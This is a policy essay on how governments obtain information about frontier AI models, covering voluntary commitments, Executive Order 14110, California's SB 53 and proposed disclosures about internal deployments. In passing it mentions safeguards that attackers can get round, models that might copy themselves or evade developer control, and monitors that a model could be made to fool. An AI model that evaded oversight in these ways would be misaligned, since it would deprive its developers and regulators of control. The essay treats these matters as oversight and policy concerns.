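# Mandatory transparency reports on frontier AI models as a source of information for governments

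## What governments want to know about frontier models, and what a developer's report can show

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that ranks among the most capable of its time. California's law SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Since 2025, California and the European Union have required developers, the companies that train these models, to report on what the models can do, what risks they pose and what has gone wrong with them. Some reports go to the public and others to a single government office. Nearly all of them come from the developers themselves, so it matters how much a government can learn from them.

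*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, lists three practical uses officials have for information about frontier models: buying AI systems with due care, designing rules, and deciding where to spend a small enforcement budget. The abilities that worry officials most are ones that ordinary customers never use. Officials want to know whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems with little human help, coach someone with modest training through making a biological or chemical weapon, or do the work of the developer's own researchers and so bring forward the next, more capable model.

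### Why officials cannot find out for themselves

An official who asks a chatbot how to culture a dangerous virus will probably get a refusal. The refusal shows that a safeguard worked that time, but very little about what the model knows. Developers train models to decline harmful requests and add filters that block certain outputs. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, that many such safeguards are brittle and that a moderately skilled attacker can get round them. A government therefore needs to know what the model can do with the safeguards off, and normally only the developer has that version. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it up), however, outsiders can modify the model themselves.

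An official who tries a model in a chat window also misses abilities that no filter blocks. Testers get a model's best performance through elicitation, which includes careful prompting, access to tools, extra training and repeated attempts. McCaslin and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Davidson and colleagues that a single such technique can raise a model's test scores to the level of a significantly larger model. An official with an afternoon can't try these techniques as thoroughly as a determined attacker with months.

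Somebody must then judge the answers. Bommasani and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on a test, and few ministries employ anyone who could judge answers at that level. With automated research, the obstacle is access. A developer can use a model on its own code and experiments before any outsider sees the model, and the evidence of how much the model contributes is in the developer's internal records.

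Governments have some testers of their own. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that several developers share details of their evaluations with national AI safety institutes. But testing before a release depends on the developer's cooperation and is sometimes done under severe time pressure. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that frontier developers have the fullest information about their models' capabilities and risks, and that policy should start from that fact.

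### Five documents

Developers disclose information in five forms. Much of the argument about transparency laws is confused because people expect one form to serve the purpose of another.

| Document | Who writes it | Who reads it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The developer | The public and officials | Before testing; the developer revises it over time |
| System card or transparency report | The developer, sometimes with outside testers' results | The public and officials | At a model's release |
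| Confidential risk filing | The developer | One government office | On a legal schedule or around a release |
| Incident report | Usually the developer | A government office, sometimes the public | After something has gone wrong |
| Answer to a regulator's question | The developer | The regulator that asked | When the regulator asks |

A safety framework, which SB 53 calls a "frontier AI framework", is a developer's standing document on how it tests for dangerous capabilities and what it does when it finds them. An official who reads only the framework learns what the developer intends to do but nothing about any particular model.

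A system card describes a model's tests, scores and safeguards. SB 53 requires a public transparency report when a developer releases a frontier model, and a system card may serve as one. Developers have mostly chosen their own layouts. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) counted 947 different section names in the documentation of five frontier models and 100 models on the sharing site Hugging Face, which suggests that such documents are hard to compare.

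In principle, a confidential filing can include information too sensitive to publish, such as test details that would help an attacker. Under SB 53, the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives a confidential summary of the risks from a developer's own use of its models. In the EU, developers that sign the code of practice give a confidential Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models.

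An incident report records an event, such as an intrusion or a model acting outside its bounds. It is better evidence than a test in one respect, because the event happened, but it comes too late to prevent the event, and the developer usually makes the first judgement on whether it counts as an incident. Regulators can also put questions to developers, which the AI Office can do formally through a request for information. Here the government picks the subject, unlike in the sources above, but a regulator can only ask good questions if it knows roughly what there is to ask about.

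### What makes a test result usable

For regulators, capability evidence means test results detailed enough for a reader to judge what the model can and cannot do. If a developer reports only a score, such as 60 per cent on a biology test, the reader still needs the task, the model version, the elicitation method, the number of attempts, a human baseline, a threshold and some idea of what result would have counted as a fail.

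Even the format of a test's answers can affect what its results show. OpenAI's system card for o3 included a virology test in which the model chose one correct answer from several, and o3 scored 59 per cent, the same as its predecessor o1. SecureBio, which built the test, recommends a harder format in which the model must pick out every correct answer. When SecureBio ran both models that way, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format had reached its ceiling and so hid a real gain in ability. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 report gave readers even less information about one of its tests, a private set of 33 "bioweapons knowledge questions". It included no sample question, so readers could not tell whether the questions called for looking up facts or for planning.

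The version matters because developers often test a model before they finish it, or test it with safeguards on. Removing safeguards can unexpectedly lower a model's score. McCaslin and colleagues found this on two chemical and biological tests in OpenAI's report on o1, perhaps because the training that removes refusals also slightly damages the model. They ask developers to test both versions and label each.

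Elicitation is the hardest item for an outsider to assess, and developers tend to describe it in a phrase. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer half marks on this point because that developer's framework lists prompting, fine-tuning and tool use but doesn't explain why these would match the effort a real attacker would make.

Scores also need to be compared with human performance. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, which made it look like a steady improvement on them. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores to the same chart. The model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one of the six.

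A threshold is the level at which a capability becomes a concern. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) explains that it can be a test score, a number of software vulnerabilities found from a known list, or a comparison with what attackers can already do. The developer should fix the threshold before running the test, since one chosen afterwards can always be set just above the model's score. A fail condition concerns the overall verdict. If the developer concludes that a model is not dangerous, the report should name the results that would have led it to conclude the opposite. McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers file these conditions in advance with an outside body.

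Reed and two colleagues used the STREAM criteria to assess three reports from spring 2025, before the law required such reports. The reports covered o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report met 16 of 23 criteria in part or in full. No report gave an example question, a full account of elicitation or a concrete fail condition. Reed and colleagues had also helped to write STREAM, which came out after the three reports, and they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. The results probably overstate the quality of reporting across the industry, because the reports they chose were among the most detailed available. STREAM states that it grades only how tests are reported, not how good they are, so a developer could earn full marks for a clear description of a bad test.

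### No successes in five attempts

The number of attempts deserves a worked example, because "the model did not complete the task" is the sentence on which many reassuring conclusions rest. Suppose that a model succeeds at some hacking task with a true probability p on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest success rate that still fits a run of failures, at the usual 95 per cent level, set that chance equal to 0.05 and solve:

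p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all five attempts at a task, the upper bound on its success rate is about 45 per cent, because a model with that rate would still fail five times running about once in twenty. After twenty straight failures the bound drops to about 14 per cent, and it takes roughly 300 to bring it down to 1 per cent. At a 14 per cent success rate, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 78 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

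These figures apply only to the model as the developer tested it. If the testers gave it poor tools or stopped it too early, both the observed zero and the 14 per cent bound may be lower than the rate a better set-up would produce. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) similarly models dangerous-capability testing as a way to estimate a lower bound on what systems can do. More attempts reduce statistical uncertainty but do not correct for weak elicitation, so a report that gives the number of attempts without describing the set-up leaves the harder problem unaddressed.

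### Would developers disclose without a law?

Economists have a well-known argument that firms will voluntarily reveal even bad news. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates it with a seller of apples in closed boxes. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may stay silent or state a minimum, but may not lie. If he says "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. Buyers always assume the worst quality that fits the statement, so the seller does best to state the true number. Economists call this unraveling. The best sellers speak up, which makes silence look worse, so the next best speak up too, and so on down.

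Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for what he called games of persuasion. In one of his examples, a regulated firm holds several pieces of data and may conceal any of them from its regulator but not falsify them. If communication costs nothing and the regulator can detect any withholding, it treats each omission as very bad news and the firm discloses everything. Under these conditions, a duty to disclose would add nothing to a ban on lying.

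The argument works only for claims that somebody can verify. Grossman contrasted the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world, which nobody can check because "best" has no definite meaning. A developer's statement that its model gives no meaningful help to a would-be weapon maker is much closer to the doctor's claim. Precise results are only somewhat easier to verify, since repeating them may require a private version of the model, private tools and private questions. A diamond buyer can find out later whether the seller told the truth, but a government cannot wait for an attack to find out whether a developer did. Bommasani and colleagues point to oil companies whose internal climate projections were accurate while their public statements stressed uncertainty. They do not attribute the same motives to AI developers, but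 whatever a developer's motives, officials cannot tell whether it is being candid without verification.

Readers must also know what the developer tested. Grossman's buyers can see the size of the box and know that the seller has counted the apples, but an official reading a system card doesn't know which tests the developer ran or how many times. A missing result may mean that the developer never ran the test, disliked the outcome, or withheld the details for fear of helping an attacker. Because that last reason can be a good one, an official who treated every gap as proof of danger would often be wrong. According to the literature review in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), unraveling fails when the audience is unsure how much evidence the sender has and the sender cannot prove that it has none. Milgrom's paper includes a version in which the interested party reports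 the most favourable data and withholds the rest, much as a developer does in a selective system card.

*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) presents a model in which the result holds even when disclosure is costly, unless disclosing would leave some firms worse off than if everyone believed the worst of them. A bigger difficulty, which neither 1981 paper had reason to consider, is that a high score on a hacking test may attract customers and alarm regulators at the same time. There is then no single worst result for everyone to infer from a firm's silence.

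A reporting law can strengthen the two premises, for instance by listing what developers must cover, so that gaps are visible, or by giving someone the power to check. It can also produce more documents without strengthening either premise. Five questions distinguish these outcomes, and they apply equally to voluntary promises, SB 53, the EU code and the newer laws that bring in outside auditors.

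1. Who chooses the content: the developer, or a rule that fixes the topics and the level of detail?
2. Who receives it? A public document draws many critics, while a confidential one can carry more sensitive detail to fewer readers.
3. Who can check it, and with what access to the model, the tests and the records?
4. When does it arrive? A report that comes after release cannot affect the decision to release, and for a model with published weights that decision is often irreversible.
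5. What follows if it is wrong: a correction, a penalty, or nothing?

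## Before the statutes: voluntary commitments and the US federal reporting order, 2023–2025

Between July 2023 and January 2025, the US government tried two ways of getting information about frontier models. It first collected public commitments from the companies, as Britain, South Korea and the G7 countries did, and then ordered companies to answer its questions in confidence. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, but nobody cancelled the commitments.

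### Promises to the public and promises to governments

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Eight more signed in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was not among the 16.

Under the sixth commitment, a company would publish a report on every significant new model it released. The report would cover the model's limitations, its safety evaluations and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. A company could withhold results on dangerous capabilities if it judged that publishing them would be irresponsible. The commitment set no deadline for the report.

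The companies made a weaker promise to governments, agreeing to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. They could begin by joining a forum. The text included no date for sending the information and no office to receive it.

The July version of the reporting promise also applied only to models more powerful overall than any then released, so a company could launch the world's second-best model without having to publish a report. The September version instead compared each new model with the company's own best.

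At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a second set of promises, this time including xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. More companies had signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK government, 2024) by February 2025. The signatories promise to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris, and to be open about how they carry it out (text archived by AGORA, 2024). They may withhold anything that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society.

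Signatories "should still share more detailed information" with trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate". A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters. Britain announced the commitments jointly with South Korea and had its own testing institute, but the text gave it no particular claim to an American company's information unless the company chose to treat it as a trusted actor.

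The G7's version, the Hiroshima AI Process, uses a questionnaire that the OECD, an intergovernmental research body of mostly wealthy countries, has run since February 2025. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes 39 open-ended questions under seven headings, such as risk evaluation, security and incident management. The reports give governments no information that the public doesn't also get, because the OECD bars confidential information from them. The OECD publishes the reports without reviewing or verifying them.

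### How well the companies kept their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest test of those commitments. The team broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's public documents, up to the end of 2024, for evidence on each one. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company met 53 per cent of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent.

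That average overstates compliance. The mean score for watermarking AI-generated images and audio was 92 per cent, partly because the eight companies that make no such models passed automatically. The mean for public reporting was 64 per cent. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to advertise them, but only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI reported safety evaluations, the results a government needs most.

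The worst scores were for protecting model weights. The mean is 17 per cent in the paper's abstract but 23 per cent in its results section. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which scores zero in the text and full marks in the table.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government. Both had signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, that let its staff work directly with their models. The other companies belonged to the institute's consortium, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that members passed non-public information to officials through it. Meta had counted its public releases as information sharing, but the scorers did not accept that.

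Because the study relied on public evidence, a company that briefed officials privately without disclosing it would have scored zero here. The scores also cannot show that the commitments changed any company's behaviour. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September group 45 per cent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices simply fitted the commitments better.

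The Hiroshima reports are even less informative about particular models. By late November 2025, 24 organisations had produced reports of 9 to 60 pages. Bogen and colleagues found that 13 described company-wide practice, 10 mixed company policy with material on specific models, and one concentrated on models. They concluded that the open format makes the reports hard to compare. Researchers at the University of Tokyo proposed scoring or ranking the reports but met objections.

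The OECD's (2025) list of reporting organisations includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta or xAI. The OECD (2026) then launched a simpler questionnaire, aimed particularly at small and medium-sized firms. The 31 reports it dates 2 October 2026 include those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as well as the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school. An official could learn from these reports how organisations set up AI governance, but would need other sources for evidence of what a frontier model can do.

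### What the Transparency Index measures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose, from training data to the effects of a model in use. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. In June 2025, when the 2024 edition was still the latest, Bommasani and colleagues told California that the industry showed "systemic opacity in key areas". *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported an average of about 40.

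Changes in the team's method may explain much of this movement. In 2024 the team asked companies to submit reports, and they disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. For 2025 it rewrote the indicators, added companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI, and gathered the evidence itself for six of the 13 companies. Companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher, so that last change alone could have lowered the average.

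Still, some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. OpenAI and Meta had led the six companies that appear in all three editions, but by 2025 they were the two lowest of the six.

Wan and colleagues found that companies tended to publish evaluations of capabilities and risks, but gave limited insight into their methods and too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. This matters to regulators because a model trained on the answers can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

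A high score on the index gives little information about dangerous capabilities. IBM, which doesn't compete at the frontier, scored 95, and xAI scored 14. But Mamirov and colleagues gave xAI about 80 per cent. They used language models to judge the public documents and gave safety evaluation and critical risks 45 per cent of the marks. The index devotes 34 of its 100 indicators to the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing power, so a company can score badly on it while publishing a good deal about safety.

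Rishi Bommasani co-wrote the California report, the index and the White House study, and the study's method draws on the index. The agreement among the three about opacity is therefore weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

### Models that arrived before their system cards

The timing of a report is easier to check than its content, but neither the Seoul text nor the White House text says when a report is due. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025, calling the release experimental, without a model card, which is its name for a system card. A short card followed on 16 April, 22 days later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them. Without an agreed deadline, there was no standard for deciding who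 was right.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. That position was at least arguable under the scope clause of the July 2023 voluntary commitments, and OpenAI itself decided whether the clause covered the model.

xAI had less of an excuse. It launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 as the most intelligent model in the world, and published a model card on 20 August, six weeks later, after safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had criticised the omission in public. xAI had never signed the White House commitments, but it had signed at Seoul, where companies affirmed that they would publicly report their models' capabilities and limitations. Its practice then improved somewhat. In their review of the documentation for a later version, Grok 4.1, Mamirov and colleagues found that it dealt heavily with refusals, adversarial robustness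 and dual-use risk.

Since SB 53 took effect in January 2026, a developer that did what xAI did with Grok 4 would break California law as well as its own voluntary commitment.

### The order that made reporting compulsory

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to begin requiring reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, the most powerful models. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president direct industry for national defence and demand information from firms.

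Until Commerce set its own criteria, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would complete a 10^26-operation training run in about twelve days.

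Developers had to report their current and planned training, including how they protected it from sophisticated attackers, as well as who owned and held the model's weights and how the weights were protected. They also had to report the results of red-team tests and what they had done in response. Until the government issued its own testing guidance, those results had to include any tests of whether the model could make biological weapons easier for non-state groups to obtain, find and exploit software vulnerabilities, use tools to influence real or virtual events, or copy itself.

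The duty had a large gap because section 4.2 required companies to hand over the results of tests they had run but didn't require them to run any. A developer that had done little testing could comply with a report containing few results. Officials would at least have known that results were missing, because they had chosen the subjects for the reports.

### Commerce's proposed rule

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency best known for export controls, proposed a rule to put these duties on a quarterly schedule. Each quarter, a company would have to notify the bureau if it had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquired a large enough cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The bureau would then send questions on the three subjects and on anything else relevant to a model's safety and reliability or to national security. The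 company would have 30 days to answer, and seven business days to reply if the bureau asked for clarification. The bureau expected the thresholds to cover no more than 15 companies.

The follow-up questions were the most valuable part of the design. If a company reported that its model had failed a hacking test but left out the number of attempts, an official could have asked for that number and for the tools the testers had given the model.

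Opponents objected first to the legal basis. In March 2024 a House subcommittee held a hearing titled "White House Overreach on AI", and Republicans argued that the president had stretched an emergency supply law to regulate commercial software without Congress. Defenders could answer that the Commerce Department had long used the same Act to survey defence-related industries, and that section 4.2 required companies to report information but not to get permission. That answer is fairly strong for a one-off survey but weaker for a permanent quarterly reporting duty on companies that may have no defence contract.

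Critics also disliked the training compute threshold. Officials chose compute because it is easy to measure before a model exists, but it is a rough guide to what the model will be able to do. A more efficient developer could build an equally capable model below the threshold. Others worried that foreign spies would target an office that held details of the country's largest clusters and the defences around the most valuable weights. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, and Trump did so before the bureau had issued a final rule.

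As Wang and colleagues note, the commitments outlasted the order, although the companies had intended them to apply only until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect. The Associated Press reported that six technology companies signed a new voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026.

### What Commerce actually collected

In January 2024 the White House announced that Commerce had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers to report, and the bureau later described a pilot survey it had carried out that year. Commerce had published none of the answers when Trump revoked the reporting order, so outsiders could not tell which companies had replied, how fully they had done so, or whether any official had acted on the answers. The secrecy was lawful because the Act protects confidential business information, but it also means that outsiders cannot tell whether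 the order worked.

The survey probably yielded few red-team results for models above the threshold of 10^26 operations, because the leading models of the period appear to have been below it. Meta put the training of Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models of 2024, at 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the threshold, and outside estimates for GPT-4 and other leading models were also below it. The answers would therefore have dealt mostly with plans, security and computing clusters. Officials can use this information to see which companies are about to build something much larger, but it is not evidence of what the models can do.

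The evidence of capability that the government is publicly known to have obtained in this period came instead from tests before release. The US AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 under the agreements for which Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI and Anthropic a point, and published accounts of both tests in late 2024. Officials chose and ran the tests themselves, but only with the companies' consent.

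### Published reports and confidential answers

In Milgrom's model, a regulated firm discloses everything because its regulator can detect omissions. Commerce's questions would have put officials closer to that regulator's position than system cards do, because officials would have noticed if a company skipped a question, whereas a reader of a system card has no list of questions to check it against.

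Companies that broke the White House or Seoul promises risked only criticism, but a person who wilfully failed to comply with the Act could face a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The prison term is the more serious threat, since the fine is trivial for a frontier developer. The Act also lets officials inspect records and take sworn testimony, though the proposed rule relied on written answers.

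Criticism has some effect, however, when reports are public. Reed and colleagues could compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with human experts only because Google had published the model's scores. If Google had sent the figures only to Commerce, the check would have depended on the bureau's staff. Public reports also survive a change of government. A new administration ended the questioning with one signature, and the answers to the 2024 survey remain with Commerce, but anyone can still read the system cards from that year.

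Outside estimates put the training of xAI's Grok 4 above 10^26 operations. If the proposed rule had been in force, xAI would have had to report the training run to the Commerce Department in a quarterly notice and answer the bureau's questions about red-team results within 30 days. The public would still have waited six weeks after the model's release for its model card.

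## California's SB 53: what developers must publish and what the state receives

California first tried to regulate frontier models in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that went far beyond reporting. It would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a large model, keep the ability to shut it down, hire outside auditors and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Newsom vetoed it. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill that followed, quotes his reasons. Newsom feared that rules aimed only at the largest models would give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and he wanted any law to rest on evidence about what AI systems could do. He added that California could not wait for a major catastrophe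 before acting.

Newsom then set up a working group under Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The group's report of June 2025, by Bommasani and colleagues, recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers would disclose what they knew about their models and outsiders would get ways to check. It drew a parallel with tobacco companies, which hid their knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer.

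A month later Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he would expand SB 53 along the lines of the report. Amendments in early September removed the independent audits that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and moved risk assessments of models in internal use from public documents to confidential summaries. These changes mostly weakened the "verify" half of the working group's advice. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the law. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

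In the law's opening findings, legislators explained why they no longer relied on voluntary reports (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). They credited the major developers with making published safety frameworks an industry best practice, but found that not all developers' reporting was "consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. They called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the rest of the law does very little to standardise the reporting it requires.

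### Which companies and which risks

A company comes under SB 53 as soon as it starts to train a model that will pass the threshold of 10^26 operations. The count includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes after the first training run. For example, a model that took 8 × 10^25 operations in the first run and 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning would pass the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

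The fuller duties apply to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Investment does not count as revenue, so a start-up with billions in funding but little revenue would face only the shorter list of duties.

An earlier draft let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered. Under the final text, the California Department of Technology recommends changes each year, starting by January 2027, and only the legislature can make them. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invites public comment on the definitions. The department must consider whether anyone except the developer can verify that a model is over the threshold. At present, outsiders can only estimate a model's training compute unless the developer publishes it.

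The risk reporting in SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk only. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or use of it, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
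- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something without such oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share value does not count as damage. The definition also excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. This follows the working group's advice to consider the risk a model adds to existing risks.

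These limits affect what officials learn. If a criminal used a model as an assistant and directed each step of a billion-dollar hack, the attack would probably fall outside the second category because a human was supervising it. The definition also excludes a model's ability to do the developer's own research, and so speed up the next model, unless it leads to one of the listed harms. Developers may report on both subjects anyway, but SB 53 gives them little reason to.

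### The safety framework

A large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework that describes how it approaches ten topics:

1. building national and international standards and industry best practice into the framework;
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing whether a model has reached them;
3. applying mitigations in response to those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations before it releases a model or uses one extensively in-house;
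5. using third parties to assess risks and mitigations;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report;
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. making sure through internal governance that staff carry all this out;
10. managing catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets round oversight.

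The topics are sensible, and most come from the companies' earlier voluntary frameworks, but a developer only has to describe its approach to each one. It chooses its own thresholds under the second topic, and it could meet the fifth by saying that it brings in outsiders when it thinks their expertise would help. The Assembly committee told legislators that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

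The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version within 30 days and give a reason.

### What a transparency report has to contain

Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the developer's website address, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. None of these items is evidence of the model's capabilities.

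Large developers must also summarize the catastrophic-risk assessments they carried out under their framework, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, and any other steps they took to follow the framework. A developer that includes all this in a system card has complied. SB 53 encourages developers to match or exceed industry best practice in these disclosures, but expressly does not require it.

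In principle, a summary could be as short as this: "We assessed this model for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks under our framework. It did not reach any of our thresholds. One outside organisation took part in the cyber assessment." A reader would learn which assessments the developer made, what it concluded and roughly how far outsiders were involved. It is unclear whether a court would accept this as a summary, since the law sets no minimum. The law names no test or format, and does not mention elicitation, the number of attempts, human baselines or fail conditions.

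The law requires a summary of the assessments that the developer carried out under its own framework, so the report need not mention an ability if the framework does not provide for testing it. The developer therefore chooses the content both when it writes the framework and when it decides what to put in the summary. Biden's reporting order was stronger on this point because officials chose the subjects.

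SB 53 settles some of the arguments about timing that the voluntary commitments left open, because it requires developers to put the report online by the day of release. OpenAI's argument that GPT-4.1 needed no system card would now depend largely on how many operations were used to train the model. Google's delay in publishing a report on Gemini 2.5 Pro would also be harder to defend if that model was over the threshold. However, SB 53 exempts access that a developer gives to outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate a model, and a developer might try to stretch that exemption to cover a release it calls experimental.

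The law does not require developers to publish the report before release, and no office reviews the report or approves the model. A government that wanted to influence a release would therefore get the report no earlier than the public.

### The confidential summary of internal use

Transparency reports cover only models that a developer releases, but companies often use a new model themselves for weeks or months before release, and some models are never released. To address this, SB 53 requires large developers to send Cal OES, the governor's emergency office, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. Summaries are due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer sets and gives Cal OES in writing.

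Cal OES must restrict access to the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so journalists and researchers cannot obtain them. This confidentiality is reasonable if it persuades companies to be frank about unreleased models. However, the law requires Cal OES to review the incident reports that developers send but not the summaries, though it may well read them carefully and act on what it finds. The law also allows Cal OES to pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government, but that clause does not mention the summaries. Nor are they part of the annual digest of incidents that Cal OES must publish from 2027.

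SB 53 also does not give Cal OES the power to ask follow-up questions, a power that the Commerce Department's proposed 2024 rule would have given federal officials. If a developer writes in its summary to Cal OES that "internal use poses low risk", an official who wants to know why must rely on the developer to explain voluntarily.

### What a useful summary would contain

SB 53 specifies only the subject of these summaries. To fill this gap, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes 15 questions for developers. The questions focus on models that do "privileged tasks", such as AI research, writing training code, generating training data and testing other models. They cover models that are also sold to the public, because a model that customers use for email could be writing its successor's training code inside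 the company.

Their questions fall under four headings:

| Heading | Examples of what a developer would report |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on public tests of research and software engineering; the share of the company's internal computing that goes to these models; any large jump over the public models, for instance in hacking |
| Usage | The tasks the models do; whether they run without human steering for seconds, hours or days; the share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews |
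| Safety mitigations | The monitoring in place; whether staff have tried to make a model fool the monitors; scores on tests of misaligned behaviour |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; which worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it plans to respond |

Some of these answers would give officials useful evidence. If a developer reported that experts had reviewed 90 per cent of changes to its training pipeline in January and 40 per cent in July, an official who did not understand the code would still know that people were handing control of an important process to models. The official could also compare developers, but SB 53 does not make this possible because each developer may answer different questions.

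Companies would find some of the answers awkward to give. A shift of computing power towards internal use could tell competitors that a new model was coming and lead them to speed up their own work, and a detailed account of the monitoring could help someone evade it. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving the public a general version and giving the details to regulators or trusted outside evaluators. They recommend a report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of its models changes significantly. Requiring earlier reports after significant changes is better than relying on a fixed schedule alone, under which a model introduced just after a quarterly summary could be in use for almost three months before Cal OES heard about it, and much longer if the developer had chosen a slower schedule.

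Charnock and colleagues also picked four disclosures to put first, as the most useful for the least burden:

- the worrying behaviours that a company monitors, and its planned responses;
- in broad terms, how the capabilities of internal models differ from those of public ones;
- the mitigations in place;
- the share of changes to the training pipeline that experts review, and how they do it.

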